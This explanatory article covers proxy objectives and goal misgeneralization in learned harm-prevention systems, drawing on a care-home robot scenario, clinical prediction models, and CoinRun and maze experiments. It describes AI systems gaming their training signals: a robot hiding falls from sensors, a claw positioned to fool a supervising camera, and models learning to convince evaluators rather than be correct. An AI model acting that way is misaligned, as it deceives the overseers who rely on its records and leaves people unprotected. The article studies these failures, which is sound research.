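# Proxy objectives and goal misgeneralization in learned harm-prevention systems

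## What it means to train a system to prevent harm

Harm-prevention systems are machine-learning systems that developers build so that fewer people get hurt. Some only produce estimates or labels. For example, a hospital model estimates which patients are likely to fall, and a *guard model* classifies a chatbot's incoming prompts or its responses as harmful or harmless, usually so that other software can filter them. Other systems take physical action, such as a car that brakes for a pedestrian or a robot that offers someone an arm. Developers build both kinds by *training*, in which an algorithm uses many examples or trials to adjust the system's internal parameters in whatever direction improves a score.

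The score is the *training signal*, and it is computed from records of harm rather than from harm itself. A record might be a nurse's database entry about a broken hip, a spike from a pressure sensor, or an annotator's label on a piece of text. *Target harm* is the real injury or damage to people that the designers want to prevent. *Recorded harm* is the part of target harm that reaches the training signal through labels, reports or sensors. The *recording probability*, which is the chance that a harmful event leaves a record, links the two.

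### Signals, policies and goals

For a predictor or a filter, the training signal measures how far each output is from the label someone gave the example. For an agent, it is usually a *reward*, a number the agent receives as it acts. The agent's *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as R(s, a, s′). Standard training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early reward count more than late reward. The paper uses "goal" and "reward function" as synonyms, so a goal in this sense is a way of scoring what happens and need not involve a mental state.

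A *proxy* is a quantity that tracks the target in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese almost always require the same route. They call a situation *non-distinguishing* when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a situation provides no evidence against the proxy, however long it continues.

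*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system encountered in training and those it encounters in use. Many shifts are harmless. For example, new wallpaper in the maze changes the image, but the same actions still achieve both goals. Moving the cheese makes the two goals require different actions.

The *learned goal* of a system is the goal that best predicts what the trained system does, including in new situations. This behavioral definition is in the spirit of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). *Goal Misgeneralization* calls behavior consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. Several goals may fit the same behavior, especially if the system has been observed only in training.

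### A robot that prevents falls

For example, a care home might buy a robot to prevent falls. The robot can walk beside residents, move furniture, switch on lights and call a nurse. The training algorithm has no direct access to falls, so the designers subtract one point from the reward for each recorded fall. A fall is recorded when a floor pressure sensor registers an impact or a staff member files an incident report.

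A *causal influence diagram* sets out this arrangement as a graph of decisions, events and rewards whose arrows show what influences what. As Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the convention, squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for the utility that training maximizes, while an arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. The robot's diagram has four nodes in a row:

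> action → fall → sensor reading or report → reward

A second arrow runs from the action directly to the sensor reading or report. Besides affecting whether somebody falls, the robot can affect whether a fall is recorded, for instance by parking a laundry trolley on a sensor or getting the resident back into her chair before a nurse comes in.

No arrow runs from the fall to the reward because the fall is a *latent variable*, meaning that it influences what the designers observe but they do not observe it themselves. Friedl and colleagues state the general constraint that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything latent for the developers. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those readings, but nobody measures it, so the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine against the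 truth when they give feedback. They also stress that a variable may be latent for one party and visible to another. In the care home, the robot's camera may show the fall plainly while the people who set the reward see only an empty log.

The diagram also shows where incentives can arise. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. Preventing a fall and preventing the record of a fall both meet these conditions. The robot can also affect a resident's boredom, but if no path of arrows leads from boredom to the reward, the robot has no incentive to relieve it or avoid causing it. The formal term is *instrumental control incentive*, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a criterion for identifying one from the graph. A graph admits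 an incentive if some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce one, but this does not show whether a given robot will ever find the path.

Suppose residents fall ten times a month and each fall has a 0.8 probability of being recorded, so the log gains eight entries a month on average, ignoring false alarms. If the robot prevents two falls, the average drops to 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. If it prevents none but lowers the recording probability to 0.64, the average drops to 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. The expected reward is the same in both cases, even though there are two more falls in the second.

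### What a perfect record would still leave out

Even if the sensors caught every fall, the log would not show how much harm the robot had done or averted. By the most widely accepted definition, which is comparative, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare how well off the person is with how well off she would have been under some *default action*, and they average the shortfall, counting it as zero wherever the default would have been no better.

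Their opening example shows why outcome records alone cannot establish whether a treatment causes harm. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% under either treatment, so the outcome records look the same. Yet the first treatment kills nobody, while the second kills 20% of patients, half of whom (10% of all patients) would have recovered without it. Identifying this difference requires a causal model of what the treatments do as well as a count of deaths.

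Likewise, when a resident falls while holding the robot's arm, the log shows one fall. Whether the robot harmed her depends on whether she would have stayed on her feet under ordinary care, and someone has to decide that ordinary care is the right comparison. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a system trained on any objective computed only from circumstances, actions and outcomes will become needlessly harmful after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if it retrains afterwards. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is in a care home. A later, competing definition of harm adds the condition that some other available action would have turned out better, but Richens and colleagues object that it classifies harmless actions as harmful. The ordinary sense of "harm" is enough for counting injuries, but not for crediting or blaming the robot.

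### Three ways for the robot to fail

Imagine that after some months the log looks excellent and residents are still falling. At least three different histories could lead there.

In the first, the designers gave the robot a *misspecified signal*, one that gives high scores to behavior they do not want. During training, the robot happened to leave its trolley on a sensor, a resident fell there, and the robot received no penalty. Training strengthened whatever had led the robot to leave the trolley there, so it got better at hiding falls, which the signal already rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a similar real case. Human supervisors watching through a camera rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.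 The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for goals that are imperfect proxies of the intended ones. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even when the feedback is always correct, as in a training home where the sensors cover every floor, nothing can muffle them, and a nurse checks each alarm against video. The robot loses a point for each fall and for nothing else. It can prevent alarms only by preventing falls, so the goals "fewer alarms" and "fewer falls" lead to the same actions. Then the robot moves to a second home, where there are thick rugs that deaden the sensors. It can still steer well and steady a resident. But it learned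 the goal "fewer alarms", so it spreads rugs wherever residents tend to stumble.

In a *capability failure*, the system lacks the skill or understanding to prevent harm, regardless of its goal. Suppose the robot was trained on sudden falls, and a resident in the new home, wrapped in a blanket, slides slowly out of an armchair. The robot does not recognize this as a fall and steers around the resident.

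Whether a failure comes from limited capability or from goal misgeneralization affects both how dangerous it is and how to fix it. A robot that misses slow falls leaves residents roughly where they would have been without it, whereas one that competently pursues fewer alarms uses its skill against the people who might notice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that incompetence risks accidents, but a capable agent with a wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, a model of how the world changes and a model of reward. Improving the world model would usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently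 toward the wrong goal.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through reward. It occurs when an agent in an environment unlike its training gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They call the reward used in training the *intended objective* and the one the agent appears to optimize its *behavioral objective*. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare how probable the agent's path through the environment would be if it came from something pursuing one of a range of possible rewards, and if it came from a mechanical rule with no goal. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation and the reward is still low. On a small grid with constructed paths, they calculated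 a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing path came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.0674 for a path that showed a failure of capability. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learning system, with or without reward. They also require that, in the new setting, the system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch.

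The extra condition changes how some cases are classified. For example, a robot in a new building might lay rugs skillfully but have lost any ability to keep a resident from falling. This is still goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because the robot could not have done what its designers wanted even with the right goal.

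The idea of goal misgeneralization is harder to apply to predictors and filters. Langosco and colleagues think capability and goal are hard to distinguish in systems that only learn to match labels. Suppose a guard model blocks a programmer's question about how to kill a process on her computer. It has probably learned a *shortcut*, an easily learned feature (here the word "kill") that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label is meant to identify. It is less clear what it would mean for the model to have also pursued a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues' test partly clarifies this. If a few corrected examples are enough to fix the model, it already had the capability it needed.

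### Cases that resist sorting

Real failures often do not fit one category, and the robot in the second home is already hard to classify. Langosco and colleagues call a failure misspecification if the system scores highly by exploiting a bad reward function, and misgeneralization if its learned goal makes it score poorly on the training reward. If the reward function subtracts one point per alarm, the rug-laying robot scores very well, and the fault lies in the signal. If it subtracts one point per fall that the nurse confirms on video, and she would have gone on to check the rugs, the robot scores badly, and the fault lies in generalization. The robot and its training are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in what the designers would have rewarded in a situation that never arose in training. A reward that was never given cannot have shaped the robot, so the more workable test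 uses the feedback it actually received, and by that test the robot misgeneralized.

Training feedback may be partly wrong, though. If the nurse missed three falls out of two hundred, and the robot hides falls in its new home, the three errors may have taught it to hide them, or it may have generalized badly from the 197 falls the nurse caught. The post *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting such failures by their primary cause, either incorrect rewards in training or *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a training process favor some solutions over others. This is sensible when one cause dominates, but less helpful when neither would have been enough to produce the failure alone.

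InstructGPT shows how hard it can be to tell goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification. OpenAI trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues first suggest goal misgeneralization. Training may have included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fit nearly all the feedback. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred such answers, in which case the training signal was misspecified. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed among themselves. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case remains unclear, although Ngo and colleagues later cite it as a conjectured instance of goal misgeneralization "rather than reward misspecification".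 Deciding between these explanations would require the scores that labelers gave to similar answers during training, because the model's answer alone is consistent with both.

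## How harm becomes labels, reports and sensor readings

Some harm is lost at each step between an injury and a training label. Suppose a resident of the care home slips in her bathroom at three in the morning and bruises her hip. Her fall can affect a machine's training only if a person or sensor detects it, someone reports it, a clerk or program converts the report into a code, and the developers' rules turn that code into a label.

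### What each step loses

Harms first go missing from the record when nobody notices them. A resident who falls may get up by herself and forget the fall by breakfast. Other injuries, such as pressure sores, develop over days, so there is no single event for a floor sensor to register. A care assistant who does see a bruise may still not report it because she is busy or worries about being blamed.

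Coding then reduces a description to a few fixed values. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 91% of whom had a heart rate coded as 0. The code meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. In a model fitted to the data, that 0 lowered the predicted risk, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for patients they judge to be healthy.

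Labeling discards any information that the developers' rule does not cover. If the rule counts only falls that cause a fracture, a night when someone falls and bruises a hip gets the same label as a night when nothing happens.

### The recorded-harm formula

Let H be the number of harmful events that occur under some action a, and let R be the number that reach the training signal. If each event has a recording probability of q(a), then

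> E[R | a] = E[H | a] × q(a)

The expected recorded harm under an action equals the expected harm times the recording probability. The recording probability is the product of four chances: that someone notices the event, that someone reports it once noticed, that the code preserves it, and that the labeling rule counts it. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, the product is about 0.65, so about 35% of the harm goes unrecorded even though no single step loses more than 20%. If recording probabilities differ between kinds of harm, the formula applies to each kind separately and the results are added. False alarms would add another term.

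Both factors can depend on the action, as with the care-home robot, which could prevent falls or keep them out of the log. People can also change the recording probability unintentionally, sometimes through measures that reduce harm. Suppose a home has 100 injuries a year and records half of them. It then introduces nightly checks, which reduce the injuries to 90 and raise the recording probability to 0.7. Recorded injuries rise from 50 to 63, so a signal based on the log would penalize the checks.

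Uneven recording also misleads a system that only makes predictions. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people. Half of each group is frail, with a 16% chance of injury, and the other half is robust, with a 4% chance. The groups suffer the same harm, but an injury is twice as likely to be recorded in group A as in group B.

| | People | Injured | Recording probability | Recorded as injured | Risk the predictor learns |
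|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, frail | 500 | 80 | 0.8 | 64 | 12.8% |
| Group A, robust | 500 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Group B, frail | 500 | 80 | 0.4 | 32 | 6.4% |
| Group B, robust | 500 | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.6% |

Standard training methods fit a predictor to the frequency of the labels, so with enough data its predictions match the figures in the last column. If the people in charge offer help to everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, all the frail people in group A get help and nobody in group B does. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the wrong figures more precise. Testing the predictor on records left out of training would not expose the error, because those records have the same gaps.

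Under-recording does less damage when it affects everyone equally. If the recording probability were 0.6 for everyone, the predictor would learn 9.6% for frail people and 2.4% for robust people in both groups. These figures are too low, but they still rank people in the right order. Withholding group membership from the predictor would produce the same figures, but only if nothing else in the data, such as an address or an insurer, revealed the group.

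### Cost as a label for need

A widely used commercial algorithm made roughly this error. American health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most and assumed these were the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.

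*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) linked the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital to their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. On average, the Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than the White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, which means that less money is spent on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient. The cost data therefore understate how sick Black patients are relative to White patients.

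The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This could happen even if every record was accurate. The hospital may have known each patient's exact cost, and by some measures of predictive accuracy cost even looked like an effective proxy for health. The signal was misspecified because it rewarded accurate predictions of cost rather than health. Obermeyer and colleagues could see this because they could compare cost with a second measure of health, a count of illnesses. That count has gaps too, because it depends on diagnoses and the Black patients had fewer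 outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the true disparity was larger than the measured one.

### When treatment hides the danger

Accurate records of harm can still mislead when someone has already acted to prevent it. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its systems learned rules that people could read, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

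As Caruana and colleagues explain, the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The problem is in the first factor of the formula, E[H | a]. The records show how often asthma patients died when the action was intensive care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know how often they would die if the action were outpatient treatment, and the hospitals had hardly any such cases.

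The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an *AUC* of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The project still chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the asthma problem in a neural network too, but they had no good way to find other patterns like it that the network had learned.

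Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a model that displays the effect of each feature as a graph. It found the asthma pattern again, and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. On this data the model was no less accurate than random forests, a less readable method, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846. A person with medical knowledge still has to notice when a graph slopes the wrong way. A doctor would see that the asthma graph is absurd, but could mistake a subtler effect of treatment for an ordinary medical fact.

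Treatment can also leave a mark that a model can detect. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A classifier trained on these X-rays could do well by detecting drains. It would then be least reliable for patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung, whom it could help most.

### Sepsis alerts and the clinicians' own suspicion

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises the same problem. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. An alert is most useful if it comes before staff suspect sepsis. But clinicians who already suspect it order blood cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics, and these orders go into the same electronic record that the model uses to compute its score.

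Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first version of the model, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, however, clinicians had already ordered a relevant test or treatment by then. Excluding scores from after the first such order as well lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the model's alerts caught only 20% of the cases.

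Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thinks some of the data behind the score probably encodes clinicians' suspicion. Epic replied that organizations with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Both could be true, since a late alert may still speed up treatment on a busy ward. Part of the fall in AUC may also have occurred because patients' records contained fewer orders at that stage, which left the model with less data. However, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a separate 2023 evaluation of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, also suggests that the alerts came late. It found a median lead time of 0 minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases.

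The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician had recognized sepsis. The redesigned version therefore depends far less on clinicians' suspicion than the first did. It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

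The size of the improvement also depends on what researchers count as a prediction. A common method takes each patient's highest score before onset. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 for the second version with this method, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint). Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap in their own hospitals, where the AUC for separate scores over the whole stay was between 0.72 and 0.83.

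The label is harder to fix than the inputs. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require worsening organ function together with a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis therefore count as not having had it, and a correct alert for one of them would count as a false positive. The label can also come late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said they would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

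An alert can help create the label that makes it count as correct. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ function is getting worse, the patient then meets the criteria for sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was small because the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals adopted the second version, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first. Neither reason rules out a larger effect, since the rate can stay the same while different patients receive the label, and the earlier alerts may already have influenced the historical rate.

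### Agency decisions as labels for child maltreatment

Child-protection data are even further removed from the harm, because the label is often an official decision. Before a child is recorded as maltreated, somebody must suspect maltreatment and report it, and an agency must investigate and conclude that the report was justified. *Implementation of SEEK in a Children's Advocacy Center* gives an estimate that 656,000 American children were recorded this way at least once in 2019, and calls the figure "undoubtedly an underestimate".

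The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool trained it to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home and place the child in foster care. According to *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, it has an AUC of 0.78. The AUC measures how well the tool predicts removals. The tool can identify children in danger only to the extent that removals track danger. If the agency watches some neighborhoods more closely than others, the tool can learn where the agency looks, as the predictor in the two-group example did.

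Hospital injury records offer a way to test this, since doctors and nurses compile them for their own purposes. If children with high scores also have more injuries in hospital records, the tool is probably detecting some real danger as well as the agency's habits. The test is imperfect because doctors' reports trigger some investigations, so the two sets of records are not fully independent. Emergency departments may also see little of children who are going hungry.

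The Medicaid study cites earlier research in which reports that an agency had *not* substantiated were highly predictive of later substantiated investigations, emergency visits and fatal injuries. Deaths are much harder to overlook than neglect, so fatal injuries are a fairly strong check on the labels. The finding suggests that a training set that counts only substantiated reports as maltreatment labels many children who are in danger as "no harm".

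Switching to medical data does not necessarily help. The same study trained a model to detect abuse and neglect in children aged ten and under using only claims to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The model detected 98.5% of the maltreated children, but it correctly cleared only 9.5% of the others, and its AUC was 0.62. Its overall accuracy was 74.8%, but these figures imply that about 73% of the children in the test had the label, so flagging every child would have been almost as accurate.

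### Robot safety questions from hospital injury reports

Developers of household robots have few accident records of their own, and Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* that waiting for more would mean serious harm to many people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have therefore turned to records of ordinary human accidents. The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects around 500,000 reports a year from about 100 American hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments. Each report includes a diagnosis code, demographic details and a short narrative, such as that a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron.

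The first set of questions is part of the ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built partly from the 338,265 NEISS cases of 2023 (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, described each situation from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, such as a parent, and wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one question, a 68-year-old woman fetches a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and the proposed action is to stand on the very edge of the chair. The system under test must say whether the action is undesirable. To make some questions harder, a language model added a fact meant to reverse the right answer.

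These questions only loosely represent the original injuries. A one-line narrative leaves out most of what happened, and the language model invents the rest. Sermanet and colleagues also made the mix of injury types more varied, so the questions do not reflect how often each injury occurs. The injury questions include 2,335,361 proposed actions for training, with no human labels, and 319 for validation, with 163 human labels. Across the whole benchmark, the best agreement with human judgment was 84.3%, which a model reached using a *constitution*, a list of behavioral rules in plain language that the developers place in the model's prompt.

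Jindal and colleagues followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which relies more on human answers and has three parts. The text part contains 319 scenarios, again based on NEISS reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately. The model has to choose the most likely injury, its severity, how the action affects the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. The video part has 287 short artificial clips and includes a question about the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. The third part pairs 164 artificial images with a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to objects it can handle within that limit. These limits come from a list inspired by safety standards for industrial robots, because hospital reports don't cover what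 a gripper can hold.

Jindal and colleagues tested models available in September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. The models were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the remaining risk. Some models recognized risks less accurately in video than in text, with accuracy 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. On the images, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the stated limit. Jindal and colleagues then gave a robotics model further training that included 200 new examples, and it broke the limits less often than any other model.

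These scores measure understanding, which a robot lacks in a capability failure, but they reveal little about a robot's learned goal. The robot that spreads rugs over floor sensors might answer every question about falls correctly. Only 41 of the 319 proposed actions in the text scenarios increase the risk, so the scenarios also rarely test whether a model can recognize that an action would make matters worse. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their five human raters disagreed too much. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the situations in which people are unsure what is dangerous.

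NEISS includes an injury only if the injured person reaches an emergency department and the staff write it down. It misses injuries that people treat at home or take to a family doctor, and deaths of people who never reach a hospital. It also leaves out near misses, which could teach a robot much about how people avoid getting hurt. Harm that builds up slowly, like a pressure sore or the weakness of someone who no longer walks because a machine fetches everything, involves no single accident for a nurse to describe. Few homes in 2023 had a robot strong enough to hurt anyone, so the narratives are almost entirely about injuries that people cause to themselves or each other with objects such as knives, ladders and hot irons.

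## Why good training results leave the learned goal undetermined

Suppose the care-home robot trains in a building where the floor sensors lie under screwed-down panels. The robot cannot move or cover them, and they catch 90% of falls whatever it does. Alarms are the only record, so the robot loses one point per alarm. With a fixed recording probability, the recorded-harm formula becomes

> E[alarms | policy] = 0.9 × E[falls | policy]

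Multiplying by 0.9 changes the totals but not their order. If one policy leads to fewer falls than another, it also leads to fewer alarms, so "fewer falls" and "fewer alarms" rank all policies the same way. The building is therefore non-distinguishing in the sense defined earlier, no matter how long the robot trains there.

The robot then moves to a home where the sensors are loose mats, so its actions can now change the chance that a fall is recorded. Suppose residents there fall ten times a month without help. If the robot spends its time steadying people, they fall four times and the mats record 3.6 falls on average. If it pushes the mats under the beds, where they detect only one fall in ten, residents still fall ten times but the mats record one fall on average. A robot that learned "fewer falls" will steady people and one that learned "fewer alarms" will move the mats, even though both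 would have earned the same score in training.

Moving the mats would be goal misgeneralization, because the training signal ranked all the policies available in training in the same order as a count of real falls would have.

### When this failure can occur

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before an agent can misgeneralize in this way. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new setting. A robot trained in one corridor with one resident might just memorize a sequence of moves, and in a new building it would lack the skills to do its job rather than pursue the wrong goal. Second, some proxy must differ from the intended objective in the new setting. The agent scored well in training, so whatever goal it learned must have agreed with the reward there.

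These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a robot that meets both may still have learned "fewer falls". They are also easy to meet, because almost every practical task needs varied training and proxies are common in complex environments. Langosco and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm.

Shah and colleagues use a numerical example to show how correct feedback can fail to rule out a wrong goal. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took a non-stop night flight, and every alternative had one stop. The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that make her choice score highest. Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. On the first occasion she paid 7, and the alternatives were a night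 flight at 4 and a day flight at 8. Under her real weights, her flight scores −10, the other night flight −12 and the day flight −13.

But the weights +1, −5 and +2 also rank her choice first, with a score of 9 against 1 and 3, and they fit the second booking too. An assistant with these weights has correctly learned that Alice dislikes stops, but it favors high prices and night travel. Among non-stop flights, it will pick the expensive one at night. Alice's two choices were sincere and the assistant matched both, so its training accuracy is 100%.

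### The first experiments

Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2022. They trained neural network agents to play simple video games adapted from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates a new layout for each level. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Unless otherwise noted, they trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which were varied enough that the agents learned to handle levels they had never seen.

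In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

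They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, and doing this in as few as 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their original agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by bumping into them. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to go for coins wherever they were.

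The original agent had two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor's goal had matched the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall. Instead it kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor behaved as though the goal was "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall". Both differed from the goal "get the coin", but nobody could have told the three apart on the training levels.

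Another game was a cheese maze like the one described earlier, with the cheese always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped much less here than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained each agent with a larger region than the last. The agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The robot could likewise learn the wrong goal even if "fewer falls" and "fewer alarms" sometimes differ in training. A few such cases might be enough to correct it, as in CoinRun, or might not.

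A second maze game removed location as a clue. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended, since "yellow things" and "lines" fit the training reward equally well.

In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy helped the agent get the real reward. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys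 in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. In the care home, a robot might similarly learn to keep residents seated. Seated residents fall less, so the habit would earn reward in training, and the robot might continue it in a home where people need to walk to stay strong.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues also describe a case they found in an existing system. Its agent had to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world in a particular order, earning points for a correct sphere and losing them for a wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

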